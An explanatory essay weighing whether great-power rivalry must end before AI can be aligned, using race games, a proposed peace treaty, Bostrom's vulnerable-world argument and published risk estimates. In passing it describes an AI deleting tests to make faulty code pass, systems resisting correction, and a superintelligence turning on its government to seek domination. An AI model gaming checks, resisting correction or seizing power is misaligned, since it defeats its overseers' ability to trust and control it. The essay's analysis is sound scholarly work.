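# Must great-power conflict be resolved before AI can be aligned?

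## What does it mean to say that peace must come before AI alignment?

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) hold that nobody can make advanced AI safe while the world's strongest states are preparing for war with one another, so governments must settle great-power conflict before the technical work can succeed. Others argue that nuclear war is the greater and more urgent danger, so preventing it should take priority over work on AI. Opponents answer that making AI safe is an engineering problem, which one country or even one company might solve while the rivalry goes on.

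A great power is a state with global interests and the military strength to defend them. In this debate the term mainly means the United States, China and Russia. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. If a programmer asks an AI system to repair a faulty program and it just deletes the tests that exposed the fault, that is a small alignment failure. Some researchers think that far more capable systems that resist correction could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. AI safety is the wider work of preventing serious harm from AI, and it includes testing, security and rules as well as alignment. Even a perfectly aligned system could cause serious harm in a war, because it would do what the army using it intended.

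The rivalry between the United States and China bears more directly on AI than any other, and in late 2026 it was neither war nor peace. On 16 November, the Trump administration tightened its limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced American AI chips in data centres abroad, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Three days later, the two presidents held their third meeting of the year, under a trade truce due to expire on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Donald Trump used the summit to reject "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, while Xi Jinping had spent the year calling for international cooperation on it.

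### Three claims under one slogan

People who say that peace must come first may mean any of three things.

On the research reading, nobody can find alignment methods while the great powers are in conflict. Suppose a team in Shanghai works out how to tell when a model is concealing its aims, but secrecy rules prevent it from sharing the result, and a team in San Francisco that needed the result gives up. Rivalry may also reduce the resources available for alignment research. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race (a contest in which arriving first is worth enough that developers may accept more risk to do so) gives states a reason to move resources from research on controlling AI to research on making it more capable. These effects would explain slow progress, but the research reading makes the stronger claim that progress under rivalry never gets far enough to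 produce alignment methods.

On the adoption reading, researchers may well find alignment methods, but rivals will not all use them while they are in conflict. Suppose a method works but adds four months to every release. This delay is a safety tax, meaning the extra time or money that a safe system requires, or the performance it gives up, compared with an unsafe one. If Washington heard that a Chinese developer was six weeks behind, it might let an American company skip the method, and Beijing might then do the same for its own developers. American politicians talk in roughly these terms. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a sentiment shared by Republicans and Democrats that the country must not lose to China, and that AI rules therefore must not slow it down. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* argues that the mere perception of an arms race is likely to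 speed up already risky development.

The word "all" matters in that reading because how many developers must adopt the method depends on how much harm one badly aligned system could do. If a single such system anywhere could cause disaster for everyone, every developer near the frontier has to adopt the method. Adoption by most of them might be enough if well-aligned systems could contain a badly aligned one.

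On the priority reading, war is the greater danger, so effort should go to preventing it first. This reading could guide a graduate choosing between a job in nuclear arms control and one in an alignment laboratory, or a donor who can fund only one of the two. "Before" here refers to the order of spending and implies nothing about whether alignment depends on peace. Believing that war is quite likely doesn't settle which work should come first. *Great power war*, a profile from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of some war between great powers before 2050 at about one in three, but still says that working directly on the risks from AI, biological weapons or nuclear weapons may do more good than working to prevent war.

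Someone who accepts the priority reading can still think alignment is feasible under rivalry. The adoption reading is also compatible with thinking war unlikely, since a tense peace is enough to make governments hurry.

### What would count as resolved

The absence of fighting is a poor guide to what "peace" means in the slogan that peace must come before AI alignment. In its profile, 80,000 Hours imagines a "tension metre" that would read highest in an all-out world war and fairly low in the years after the Soviet Union fell. The reading would have stayed high during the Cold War, even though the two superpowers never fought each other directly. The world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986.

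In the strongest sense, "resolved" means that the rivalry ends and the powers stop regarding each other as military threats, as France and Germany did after 1945. In a weaker sense, it means that tensions ease between states that remain rivals. In the weakest sense, it means that they reach an agreement on AI alone and leave their other disputes unsettled.

Recent diplomacy includes examples of that last kind. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Its aims include sharing good practice in testing advanced models and setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). After the November summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any major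 military action. He said this had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he insisted that American laboratories keep their lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

The slogan weakens with each of these substitutions. With an end to rivalry in it, the claim is that AI stays unsafe until Washington and Beijing cease to be adversaries. With lower tension, a thaw would do. With a narrow agreement, the claim is only that rivals need some deal about AI, and plenty of people who reject the slogan could sign up to that. An argument that begins by showing the need for a deal and ends by demanding an end to the rivalry has changed its meaning halfway. (The priority reading sits a little apart here. It is concerned with the chance of war, so an agreement on AI counts only as far as it makes war less likely.)

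### A requirement, or a help

To say that peace must come before AI alignment is to say that peace is a necessary condition for it. One credible route to aligned AI under continued rivalry is enough to refute that claim. The route need not be the most likely one, but each step has to be plausible while the states are still hostile. For example, a company might find a method so cheap that its rivals copy it out of self-interest. The two sides disagree about whether any such route is credible.

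Evidence that peace improves the odds of aligned AI does not by itself show that peace is a prerequisite. Suppose the chance of getting aligned AI were 60% under rivalry and 80% in a calmer world. Peace would then be well worth having, but not necessary. If the chances were 2% and 80%, someone who holds that peace must come first could fairly call it necessary in practice, and the dispute over the word would hardly matter. Most of the arguments support the claim that rivalry lowers the chance, but don't show how low it would be. For instance, 80,000 Hours calls international tension an "existential risk factor", meaning that it raises the chance of several catastrophes without having to be one itself.

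What people should do depends on whether peace is a prerequisite for alignment or only helps. If it is a prerequisite, alignment research done now is wasted unless the rivalry ends in time, and the sensible course is to delay AI or put everything into diplomacy. If peace only helps, alignment research and diplomacy can proceed at the same time. Even if peace is necessary, it might not be sufficient, since a world without military rivalry would still face the technical problem, and companies would still be in a hurry.

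### Why two states might both choose speed

The adoption reading and part of the research reading rest on the idea of a coordination failure, which is an outcome worse for all parties than one they could have reached by acting together. A small model shows how this happens. It follows the set-up of *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher on the web forum LessWrong, with numbers chosen for illustration.

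Two states each choose between speed, which means building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything) as fast as possible, and caution, which means holding off. If both choose caution, nothing changes and each scores 0. If the first state to build superintelligence keeps control of it, that state wins and scores 10, while the other scores −10. If it loses control, each state scores −90. If both choose speed, each is equally likely to build it first.

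Suppose the chance of losing control is 5%. A state that speeds alone has an expected score of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5, while its cautious rival has an expected score of −0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = −14. If both speed, their chances of winning and losing cancel out, leaving each with an expected score of −4.5 from the risk of losing control. State A's score comes first in each cell.

| 5% chance of disaster | B: caution | B: speed |
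|---|---|---|
| **A: caution** | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| **A: speed** | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

A does better with speed whether B is cautious (5 against 0) or speeds (−4.5 against −14). The same is true for B, so both choose speed and end at −4.5, when mutual caution would have given each of them 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after two suspects questioned separately who each gain by betraying the other. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from this game between the United States and China and finds that mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but that the two states settle into sabotaging each other.

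Now raise the chance of disaster to 20% and leave everything else alone.

| 20% chance of disaster | B: caution | B: speed |
|---|---|---|
| **A: caution** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **A: speed** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

If B is cautious, A now does better by being cautious too (0 against −10), but if B speeds, A still does better by speeding (−18 against −26). Each state wants to do whatever the other does, and both prefer to be cautious together. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can bring down a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), think that AI competition between countries looks more like a stag hunt than a race. Katzke and Futerman argue the same for superintelligence, but call it a "trust dilemma".

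The switch comes when the expected loss from disaster outweighs the expected gain from winning. Here disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, so the switch comes at a 10% chance of disaster. If disaster were ninety-nine times as bad, a 1% chance would be enough. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, get the same division from a differently built model, in which the outcome depends on whether the reward for being first exceeds the shared risk of hurrying.

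The two games have different implications for the slogan. In the prisoner's dilemma, no amount of trust helps, because a state that is certain of its rival's caution gains by exploiting it. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty or a smaller prize. In the stag hunt, a state needs only enough confidence that the other will hold off, which is about 44% with the numbers in the second table. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that verification, or checking that the other party is keeping an agreement, could be far from perfect and still be effective.

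Hostility still matters in the stag hunt, though. If each side valued losing to its rival at −40 instead of −10, the game would remain a stag hunt, but the confidence each side needed would rise to about 67%. This suggests that lower tension would help even where a full settlement isn't required.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) points out that governments act on the risk they perceive, and two governments may perceive it differently. If A puts the chance of disaster at 5% and B puts it at 20%, A speeds up regardless, and B, knowing this, speeds up too, so one optimistic government is enough to make both race. The model is also compatible with the opponents' answer. If alignment research brought the real chance of disaster down to 1%, and both states knew it, they would keep racing, but each would expect to lose only 0.9 from doing so.

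### What evidence would bear on each reading

The research reading would gain support if alignment work slowed or stopped where tension rose, if results were no longer shared across borders, or if governments moved alignment researchers into weapons work. It would be refuted if, while the rivalry continued, researchers found a method that demonstrably worked on very capable systems.

The adoption reading depends on whether developers and governments drop existing safety measures when a foreign rival draws close, and whether they keep the least burdensome ones. Commercial competition can easily be mistaken for evidence of this. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) distinguishes races between companies, races between companies with state backing, and races between states. If a California company cuts its testing to beat another California company, peace with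 China might not change its behaviour. Chinese motives are also harder to study than American ones. As *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes, Beijing's internal deliberations are opaque, so scholars have to infer motives from public statements and successive revisions of the rules, whereas in Washington they can read the hearings.

Whether the priority reading is right depends partly on how likely a great-power war is, how likely it is to end in existential catastrophe, and the same two estimates for misaligned AI. But these estimates aren't enough to rank the two causes. The graduate choosing a career also needs to know how much one more person would change the odds in each field, since thousands of people in governments, universities and think tanks already work on preventing war, according to 80,000 Hours.

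## Who argues that peace must come first, and why?

Carayannis and Draper (2022) make the most literal case for putting peace first. In *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, they argue that a superintelligence emerging in a world where war is still normal is an existential risk. They regard building a superintelligence as more a political problem than a technological one, and they want states to renounce war by treaty before anyone builds it.

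They describe two dangers. In AI-enabled war, a state uses a superintelligence to dominate the world, whether by cyberattack, conventional force or other means. In AI-directed war, the system fights for its own domination. The first can lead to the second, because a government might try to rein in its system during a war and the system might turn on it. In a later book chapter, *The challenge of advanced cyberwar and the place of cyberpeace*, Carayannis and Draper (2023) warn that one state might attack another just to stop it from building a superintelligence.

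Carayannis and Draper give two reasons for doubting that technical controls would prevent this. The first is that almost any ambitious long-term goal gives a system reason to gather resources, protect itself and defeat its rivals. The second is political interference. For example, programmers might build a system to serve all of humanity, and the government that owns it might then order changes so that it serves the nation instead. Carayannis and Draper think hasty changes would leave the system with conflicting goals and less trust in its programmers.

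Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. A superintelligence that appears while states still fight wars may well fight for one of them, or for itself.
2. Technical controls won't prevent this, because the system's goals push it towards domination and governments will tamper with the controls.
3. A general peace treaty would restrain both the states and the system.
4. No other social measure is likely to do so.
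5. Therefore states should adopt the treaty before anyone builds a superintelligence.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, and the two reasons for that step have different implications. Political tampering fits the adoption reading, because researchers have found a method but rivalry stops a government from leaving it in place. The other reason is that nearly every goal leads a superintelligence to seek domination. If so, it would do this in a peaceful world too, and a treaty between states would leave most of the problem unsolved.

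The prediction about tampering is also only a conjecture about how politicians would act. A government at war has strong reason to want a weapon that obeys it, and so to refuse changes that would make the system unreliable. If the changes did work, the system would be aligned with one nation.

### Would the treaty bind anyone?

Under the proposal, states would promise not to declare or fight wars against one another, and would take their complaints to the United Nations (UN) instead. The ban would cover nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber war, including versions enhanced by AI. An optional protocol would commit states to negotiate an end to their civil wars. Progress would be measured by counting deaths in conflict, and members would have to teach peace in schools. The treaty would come into force once 40 UN members had ratified it. A companion convention would forbid states to develop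 or keep cyberweapons, or weapons built on human-level AI or superintelligence.

Carayannis and Draper argue that states might join a peace treaty, relying on political scientist Giovanni Mantilla's study of the 1949 Geneva Conventions, which regulate conduct in war. Mantilla concluded from declassified American and British records that both governments weighed their own interests but also cared about world opinion and looking civilised. Carayannis and Draper expect similar pressure to work for their treaty, bringing prestige to states that sponsor it and disgrace to those that refuse. This is decent evidence that states might sign, but much weaker evidence that they would comply, because the Geneva Conventions limit how a state fights, whereas the peace treaty would bar it from fighting at all, even when it believed its survival was at stake.

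In an earlier draft, *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, Draper (2020) describes the treaty's main text as "largely symbolic and not enforceable". The substance is in five optional protocols, of which each state would have to sign at least one. The UN would enforce the two protocols against fighting wars through sanctions and then armed action, which Draper acknowledges is the existing arrangement. It could enforce the other three through sanctions at most. But the United States, China and Russia can each veto Security Council resolutions that authorise sanctions or force. The UN could therefore hardly enforce the treaty against the states most likely to build a superintelligence, though it could act against a small state that broke it.

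The UN Charter has contained a general promise of this kind since 1945, requiring members to refrain from the threat or use of force against one another. Draper cites a list of 63 conflicts since 1946 that each killed more than 25,000 people and together killed nearly 30 million.

A great power would keep its promise under the treaty if it had no pressing reason to fight and believed the same of its rivals. But such powers hardly need the treaty, which would mostly formalize a peace they already had. Powers that deeply distrust each other need it more but have less reason to rely on it.

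The stag hunt is a middle case, in which a public promise might be enough to bring about cooperation. But a promise without inspections adds little confidence, and the two states could get more from a narrower deal that they could check. The low threshold for ratification also weakens the treaty. Carayannis and Draper cite a count of around 36 UN members with no armed forces, so the treaty could come into force with only four armed states in it.

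Carayannis and Draper also want the treaty to influence the superintelligence itself. They hope it would see the treaty as evidence of what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls "coherent extrapolated volition". A system ordered to attack might then treat the order as a corruption of its principles, or worry about the disgrace of breaking its community's word. They suggest inviting a young superintelligence to sign the treaty.

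This could work on a system that already cares about human wishes or its reputation. Getting a system to care about such things is a large part of alignment, so here the treaty depends on alignment rather than helping to bring it about. Carayannis and Draper accept that a superintelligence might not share any altruistic human values, but they suggest that the treaty could also make humans look less threatening and more predictable, which might lead a system to restrain itself out of prudence. That seems possible, but only while humans could seriously harm it.

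Their claims for the treaty are mostly modest. They say it would "partly" constrain the risk, and the 2020 draft would have counted a war "10 percent less vicious" as a success. These claims make peace helpful but not necessary. The exception is their closing claim that the treaty is "likely the only social measure" that could sway a superintelligence against a war for domination, but their own companion convention weakens that claim. A verifiable ban on superintelligent weapons would provide much of the protection against AI-enabled war that they want from a general peace, and rivals could sign it while still disagreeing about everything else.

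### The case against an alliance of democracies

Nathan Robinson doesn't propose a treaty. In Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, he attacks the idea, put forward by Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, that democracies should form an "entente" and build powerful AI before the autocracies do. The word reminds Robinson of the alliances that preceded the First World War, when the division of Europe into two armed blocs allowed a local conflict to draw in all their members. His case can be put like this:

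1. If AI is as dangerous as its makers claim, the worst outcome is a world war in which both sides use it.
2. An alliance that arms itself against China makes that war more likely.
3. China's repression at home does not make it a threat to other countries, so the alliance is not needed for defence.
4. The powers could manage AI together through international institutions.
5. Therefore they should cooperate instead of racing.

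The second premise rests on the security dilemma, in which one state arms to protect itself, another sees a threat and arms in reply, and both end up less safe. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* (2023) supports this premise. It advises governments not to declare that they are in an "AI arms race" or boast of a decisive advantage, since either can frighten other states into hurrying. But its remedies are modest. They include confidence-building measures, in which states exchange information about their capabilities and intentions. The Cold War powers used such measures while they were still adversaries.

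The third premise matters most, because if China would use a lead in AI to coerce others, racing might be the lesser evil even with the added risk of war. Robinson distinguishes autocratic states from aggressive ones and argues that the United States has a much worse record of aggression, citing its wars and interventions from Vietnam to Venezuela. The distinction is sound, and defenders of an alliance do need to show that repression at home leads to danger abroad. But China's past conduct may be a poor guide to how it would behave with overwhelming technological superiority, which it has not had. Robinson's comparison is also a problem for his fourth premise. If the United States is as lawless as he says, China has good reason to build its own AI quickly and to doubt any American promise to slow down.

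His argument supports the view that peace must come first because he ranks war as the greatest danger, although he means war that AI has made worse. It gives less support to the idea that the rivalry must end, because the agreement he asks for, though ambitious, is about AI. He wants a "rational, careful framework" for the technology, worked out with China and other powers, and a UN strong enough to regulate it. He also blames capitalism, and peace between Washington and Beijing would leave that pressure in place.

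None of this shows that researchers cannot find alignment methods during a rivalry. An article in Harvard International Review comes closer, arguing that faster progress in AI leaves less time to learn how to align it, and that researchers are unlikely to succeed in time unless development slows. Rivalry matters here because it speeds up development. But slowing development by any other means would give researchers the same extra time, and the article ends by asking for "a detente on this particular technological race", without requiring the powers to settle their other disputes.

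### Reconciliation and engineered disease

Another version of the argument circulated on web forums in 2025, and it uses the language of necessity openly. It concerns biological weapons made with the help of AI:

1. AI is making it easier to design dangerous pathogens, including for small groups and for forces that fight on a great power's behalf.
2. Nobody may be able to tell who released such a pathogen, especially amid AI-made disinformation, so a state might retaliate against the wrong country.
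3. While great powers compete intensely, they have reasons to exploit these tools and to get round technical safeguards.
4. Only great powers have the reach to monitor and control the technology worldwide.
5. Therefore reconciliation between them is necessary to prevent a catastrophe.

In this argument, the catastrophe comes from people misusing AI, so the argument bears more on AI safety than on alignment. It most closely matches the adoption reading, with safeguards against misuse in place of alignment methods.

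The argument that peace must come first depends on whether safeguards could be enough without cooperation between the great powers. A government can protect its own laboratories, monitor the companies that make DNA to order and strengthen its defences against disease without asking a rival's permission. Proponents of the argument consider such measures helpful but insufficient, since a determined attacker could look for a country that lacked them. They may be right, but the claim needs evidence about how many attacks each safeguard would stop, and their argument includes none.

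"Reconciliation" also has a narrower meaning in the detailed statement, where it would be enough for the rivals to reach "minimal alignment" on a few red lines for AI and biology without ending their rivalry.

To support the argument, its author gave six chatbots a summary of it and asked how likely it was that reconciliation was necessary. Their answers, which ranged from 75% to 85%, are not evidence that it is. Developers train chatbots on much of the same text, so six similar answers are nothing like six independent judgements. The chatbots had also just read the case in favour, with no case against. Even taken at face value, the figures apply only to that minimal agreement, not to whether the wider rivalry must end.

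### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), makes a more general argument, with AI as one of several examples. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

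Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are involved. People's motives also vary widely, and many act out of self-interest while a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom sets the bar for devastation lower than existential catastrophe, at the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

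Some black balls would be dangerous even if the great powers were at peace. If anyone could build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, a few murderous people could ruin civilisation. Bostrom thinks preventing this would take intensive policing, perhaps with everyone wearing cameras and microphones. Rivalry matters for a different kind of black ball, a technology that gives powerful states an incentive to do something ruinous.

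Bostrom illustrates this with a worry from 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not. Bostrom imagines that they had instead given a 1% chance of ending life on Earth, and that settling the matter would have taken another ten years. The leaders of the American bomb project would presumably have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait. In a footnote, Bostrom applies the same reasoning to superintelligence. A leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and giving up its lead to someone willing to take greater risks.

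Applied to the slogan that peace must come first, the argument would be:

1. Under the present world order, some future technology will probably devastate civilisation.
2. Advanced AI is such a technology, because a race to build it can force developers to launch unsafe systems.
3. Only effective global governance can reliably stop such a race.
4. Governments could not build that governance quickly enough once the danger was plain.
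5. Therefore they must build it before advanced AI arrives.

Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The argument depends most on the second premise, and there he says only that a race for superintelligence could create this danger in unfavourable circumstances. How often developers face the choice depends on the size of the safety tax and on the leader's margin. If a safe system took one extra week to build and the nearest rival were a year behind, the leader could wait. The argument therefore supports the adoption reading when the safety tax is large and the race is close, but it doesn't show that researchers can't find a method for aligning AI.

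The Cold War supports the fourth premise. Throughout it, both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was possible, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Bostrom infers that it is unwise to count on a rescue negotiated at the last moment. But the same history is evidence against the view that humanity cannot survive a dangerous technology without first changing the world order. *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reference entry on the idea, traces an early form of it to a 1945 speech by the philosopher Bertrand Russell in the House of Lords. "It is not enough to make war rare", he said. He expected to see London and other cities in ruins unless the world abolished great wars altogether. Governments did not abolish war, but London was not destroyed. Russell's condition was therefore not strictly necessary over those eighty years, though this doesn't prove that the risk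 was low. Bostrom cites scholars who think that survival took a good deal of luck.

Bostrom's solution relies fairly little on peace in the sense of friendly relations between states. He grants that a dangerous first-strike weapon would be much less alarming if the powers that held it were as friendly as Finland and Sweden. He doubts that anyone could easily bring this about, so he looks to an authority that could prevent great-power wars, suppress arms races and regulate the development of dangerous technologies. It would not have to make states cooperate on other matters. *Global, selective, or both?* (2026) makes the related but narrower claim that only global agreements can prevent an arms race in AI weapons, because a country that builds them gives others an incentive to follow.

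Bostrom's authority would not have to rest on agreement. He writes that, for his hypothesis, it would in theory suffice if one superpower became dominant enough to impose safety on everyone else in an emergency. He adds that he hasn't weighed this against the other effects of such power, and he warns that a world government in the wrong hands might end political progress for good. Carayannis and Draper propose a peace treaty to prevent a very similar outcome, in which a single state can impose its will on the rest.

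## Is great-power war a greater danger than misaligned AI?

The view that resolving great-power conflict should take priority over aligning AI depends on war being the greater danger, and published estimates only partly support that claim. In most of them, AI is the more likely cause of human extinction this century, but in some, nuclear war is the more likely cause of mass death.

People comparing the two dangers often conflate the chance that a war breaks out, the chance that it kills a large share of humanity, and the chance that it ends in existential catastrophe. A single forecaster's estimates of the three can differ by a factor of several hundred.

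### How likely is a war?

80,000 Hours estimates the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three. It counts any war with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year and at least one of the United States, China, Russia and India on each side, so a border war between China and India could qualify. It thinks a third world war is much less likely.

Over the past 500 years, about two wars per century have drawn in most of the great powers. That is roughly 2% a year, and if the risk stayed constant, the chance of at least one such war between 2023 and 2100 would be 1 − 0.98^77, or about 79%. Nuclear deterrence, trade and the spread of democracy may have made these wars rarer. The eighty years without one since 1945 are some evidence that they have, but only weak evidence, because at 2% a year a gap that long would happen by chance about one time in five. After allowing for a possible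 decline, the profile's author estimated a 45% chance of a major war by 2100 and a 22% chance by 2050.

Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, had similar figures in 2023. Its forecasters gave a 20% chance of a world war before 2050 that kills more than 10 million people, an 11% chance of a large nuclear war by 2070 and a 17% chance of war between the United States and China before 2035.

### From war to extinction

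Most wars between states stay small. The Correlates of War dataset lists 95 since 1816. The median war killed 8,000 soldiers, but the mean is 334,000 because a few wars were enormous. The Second World War alone killed almost 17 million in battle.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a power law to these figures, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes a war of at least that size rarer by a constant factor. Extending the curve to a war that kills everyone gives a chance of at least 1 in 3,300 that any given war causes extinction. If a war starts every two years, the chance that at least one of the 50 wars in a century causes extinction is 1 − (1 − 1/3,300)^50, or about 1.5%.

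80,000 Hours thinks this estimate is too high, even though two flaws in the method bias it downward. Some of the data come from wars fought with cannons and horses, and the count leaves out civilians, so a war could cause extinction with far fewer battle deaths than the calculation requires. But an extinction-level war would be more than 100 times larger than the Second World War. Conventional armies could hardly manage that, and leaders would have every reason to stop first. Curves with thinner tails, which make extreme wars less likely, also fit the record well. This is probably the most serious problem, because the estimate depends on the curve's shape at sizes no recorded war has reached.

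Another method is to estimate the risk from each type of weapon and add the estimates together. 80,000 Hours puts the direct existential risk from nuclear weapons at about 0.01% over the next hundred years, and guesses that half of this, 0.005%, comes from the escalation of a major war. If biological weapons, AI, weapons not yet invented and conventional fighting each add another 0.005%, the total risk from such a war is 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000.

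The profile therefore puts the risk of an extinction-level war between 0.025%, the weapon-by-weapon sum, and 1%, which is somewhat below Braumoeller's figure. It then roughly doubles both ends to include wars that humanity survives but that permanently damage its prospects, for instance because a victorious dictatorship uses digital surveillance to entrench itself worldwide. This gives the headline range of 0.05% to 2% for lasting damage directly from war. The top is forty times the bottom, mostly because the two methods give such different results.

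The same author had earlier modelled the routes from rivalry to catastrophe, assigning a probability to each step. The total risk came to 1% to 2% before 2100, with more than 99% of it from future weapons. To illustrate with numbers from within the model's ranges, suppose there is a 60% chance that someone invents a transformative weapon, a 50% chance that a state uses it if a great-power war breaks out, and a 5% chance that its use then ends in existential catastrophe. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1.5%. Without a war, the last two might be 15% and 3%, which gives 0.27%. With these numbers, war makes this kind of catastrophe between five and six times as likely, but some of the risk remains in peacetime.

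Nearly all of the model's total comes from guesses about inventions, so it has little bearing on existing nuclear arsenals. It also omits the effects of tension that never becomes war, because its author was too unsure of them to give a number. This omission is serious here because those effects include hurried AI development.

### How much risk would peace remove?

In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), the philosopher Toby Ord tried to include such effects by imagining a button that would rule out great-power war for the next century. He guessed that pressing it would remove about a tenth of all existential risk, because states would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. He counted the Cold War as a "cold example" of such a war, so the button would remove a good deal of hostility as well as fighting.

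Ord put the total risk over the century at one in six. A tenth of that is one in 60, or 1.7 percentage points, which he loosely described as about one point. He put the risk from unaligned AI at one in ten, based on a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity within the century and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. He put the risk from nuclear war at one in 1,000.

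Great-power war accounts for between about 6% (one percentage point) and 10% (1.7 points) of Ord's total risk estimate, while unaligned AI accounts for 60%. These shares overlap because war is a risk factor that does some of its damage by making AI more dangerous. Even if removing the prospect of great-power war took all 1.7 points off the AI risk, that risk would fall from 10% to 8.3%, leaving about five-sixths of it.

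By these estimates, peace would remove about seventeen times as much risk as Ord attributes directly to nuclear war, so it is well worth having. But the estimates don't support the strong claim that great-power conflict must be resolved before AI can be aligned. Ord gives humanity an 80% chance of keeping control of its future if it builds such a system, even though he thinks great-power war remains possible this century.

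Ord wrote that each figure in his table of risks could easily be three times too high or too low. An early response, *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, argues that even this margin of error is surprisingly precise for such a subject. If the factor of three is right and also applies to his figure for war, the risk from unaligned AI is between about 3% and 30%, and the risk from war as a risk factor is between about 0.6% and 5%. The two ranges overlap slightly, so AI is probably the greater risk, but not certainly. For nuclear war alone the range is 0.03% to 0.3%, well below the range for AI.

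The same response points out that Ord never precisely defines "unaligned AI". The term might include a system that faithfully serves a power-hungry ruler, or one that upsets nuclear deterrence without anyone intending it. If his 10% includes such cases, part of what he counts as AI risk is also a danger of great-power rivalry, and peace might reduce it by more than his guess implies.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk given in February 2024, Ord updated his views but not his numbers, saying that none of his estimates had "moved that far". He judged that nuclear risk had gone up. Russia had invaded Ukraine, and the last major treaty limiting American and Russian warheads was due to expire in 2026 with no possibility of renewal. The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear arms reduction, had also left the field. He found the picture on AI mixed,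 welcoming the new attention from governments but worrying about the race between large technology companies.

More recent statements don't include comparable figures. In the podcast episode *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), Ord said the risk from AI had gone from speculative to serious, partly because newer models can pursue goals and deceive people. In early 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set its Doomsday Clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. Shapira (2026) discussed the decision with Daniel Holz, who took part in it. The clock reflects a panel's combined judgement about nuclear weapons, climate change and disruptive technologies, so it can't be used to rank them.

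### Catastrophe and extinction give different rankings

The best direct comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions, mainly on short-range political and economic questions). They worked in teams, tried to persuade one another and then gave their final probabilities. "Catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant a population below 5,000. The table combines the institute's nuclear results with the AI results reported by Hadshar.

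| Superforecasters' median | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| AI catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| AI extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

These forecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. The ranking changes because they expected most nuclear catastrophes to leave survivors. Dividing the median extinction forecast by the median catastrophe forecast roughly suggests that they expected about one nuclear catastrophe in 54 to end in extinction, compared with about one AI catastrophe in six. They considered nuclear weapons the more likely cause of both catastrophe and extinction up to 2030, with AI becoming the more likely cause of extinction sometime before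 2050.

The specialists' estimates of both catastrophe and extinction by 2100 were higher for AI. The 13 nuclear experts gave an 8% chance of nuclear catastrophe and a 0.55% chance of nuclear extinction, while about 30 AI experts gave 12% and 3% for AI. But each group was judging its own subject, and people who find a danger alarming are more likely to make a career of it. The superforecasters' ranking is better evidence because the same people assessed both dangers.

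Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so the institute partly rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say. The superforecasters who did this best gave AI extinction by 2100 a probability of 0.088%, close to the 0.074% that superforecasters as a whole gave nuclear extinction. It is unknown whether skill at predicting other people's answers implies accuracy about the distant future.

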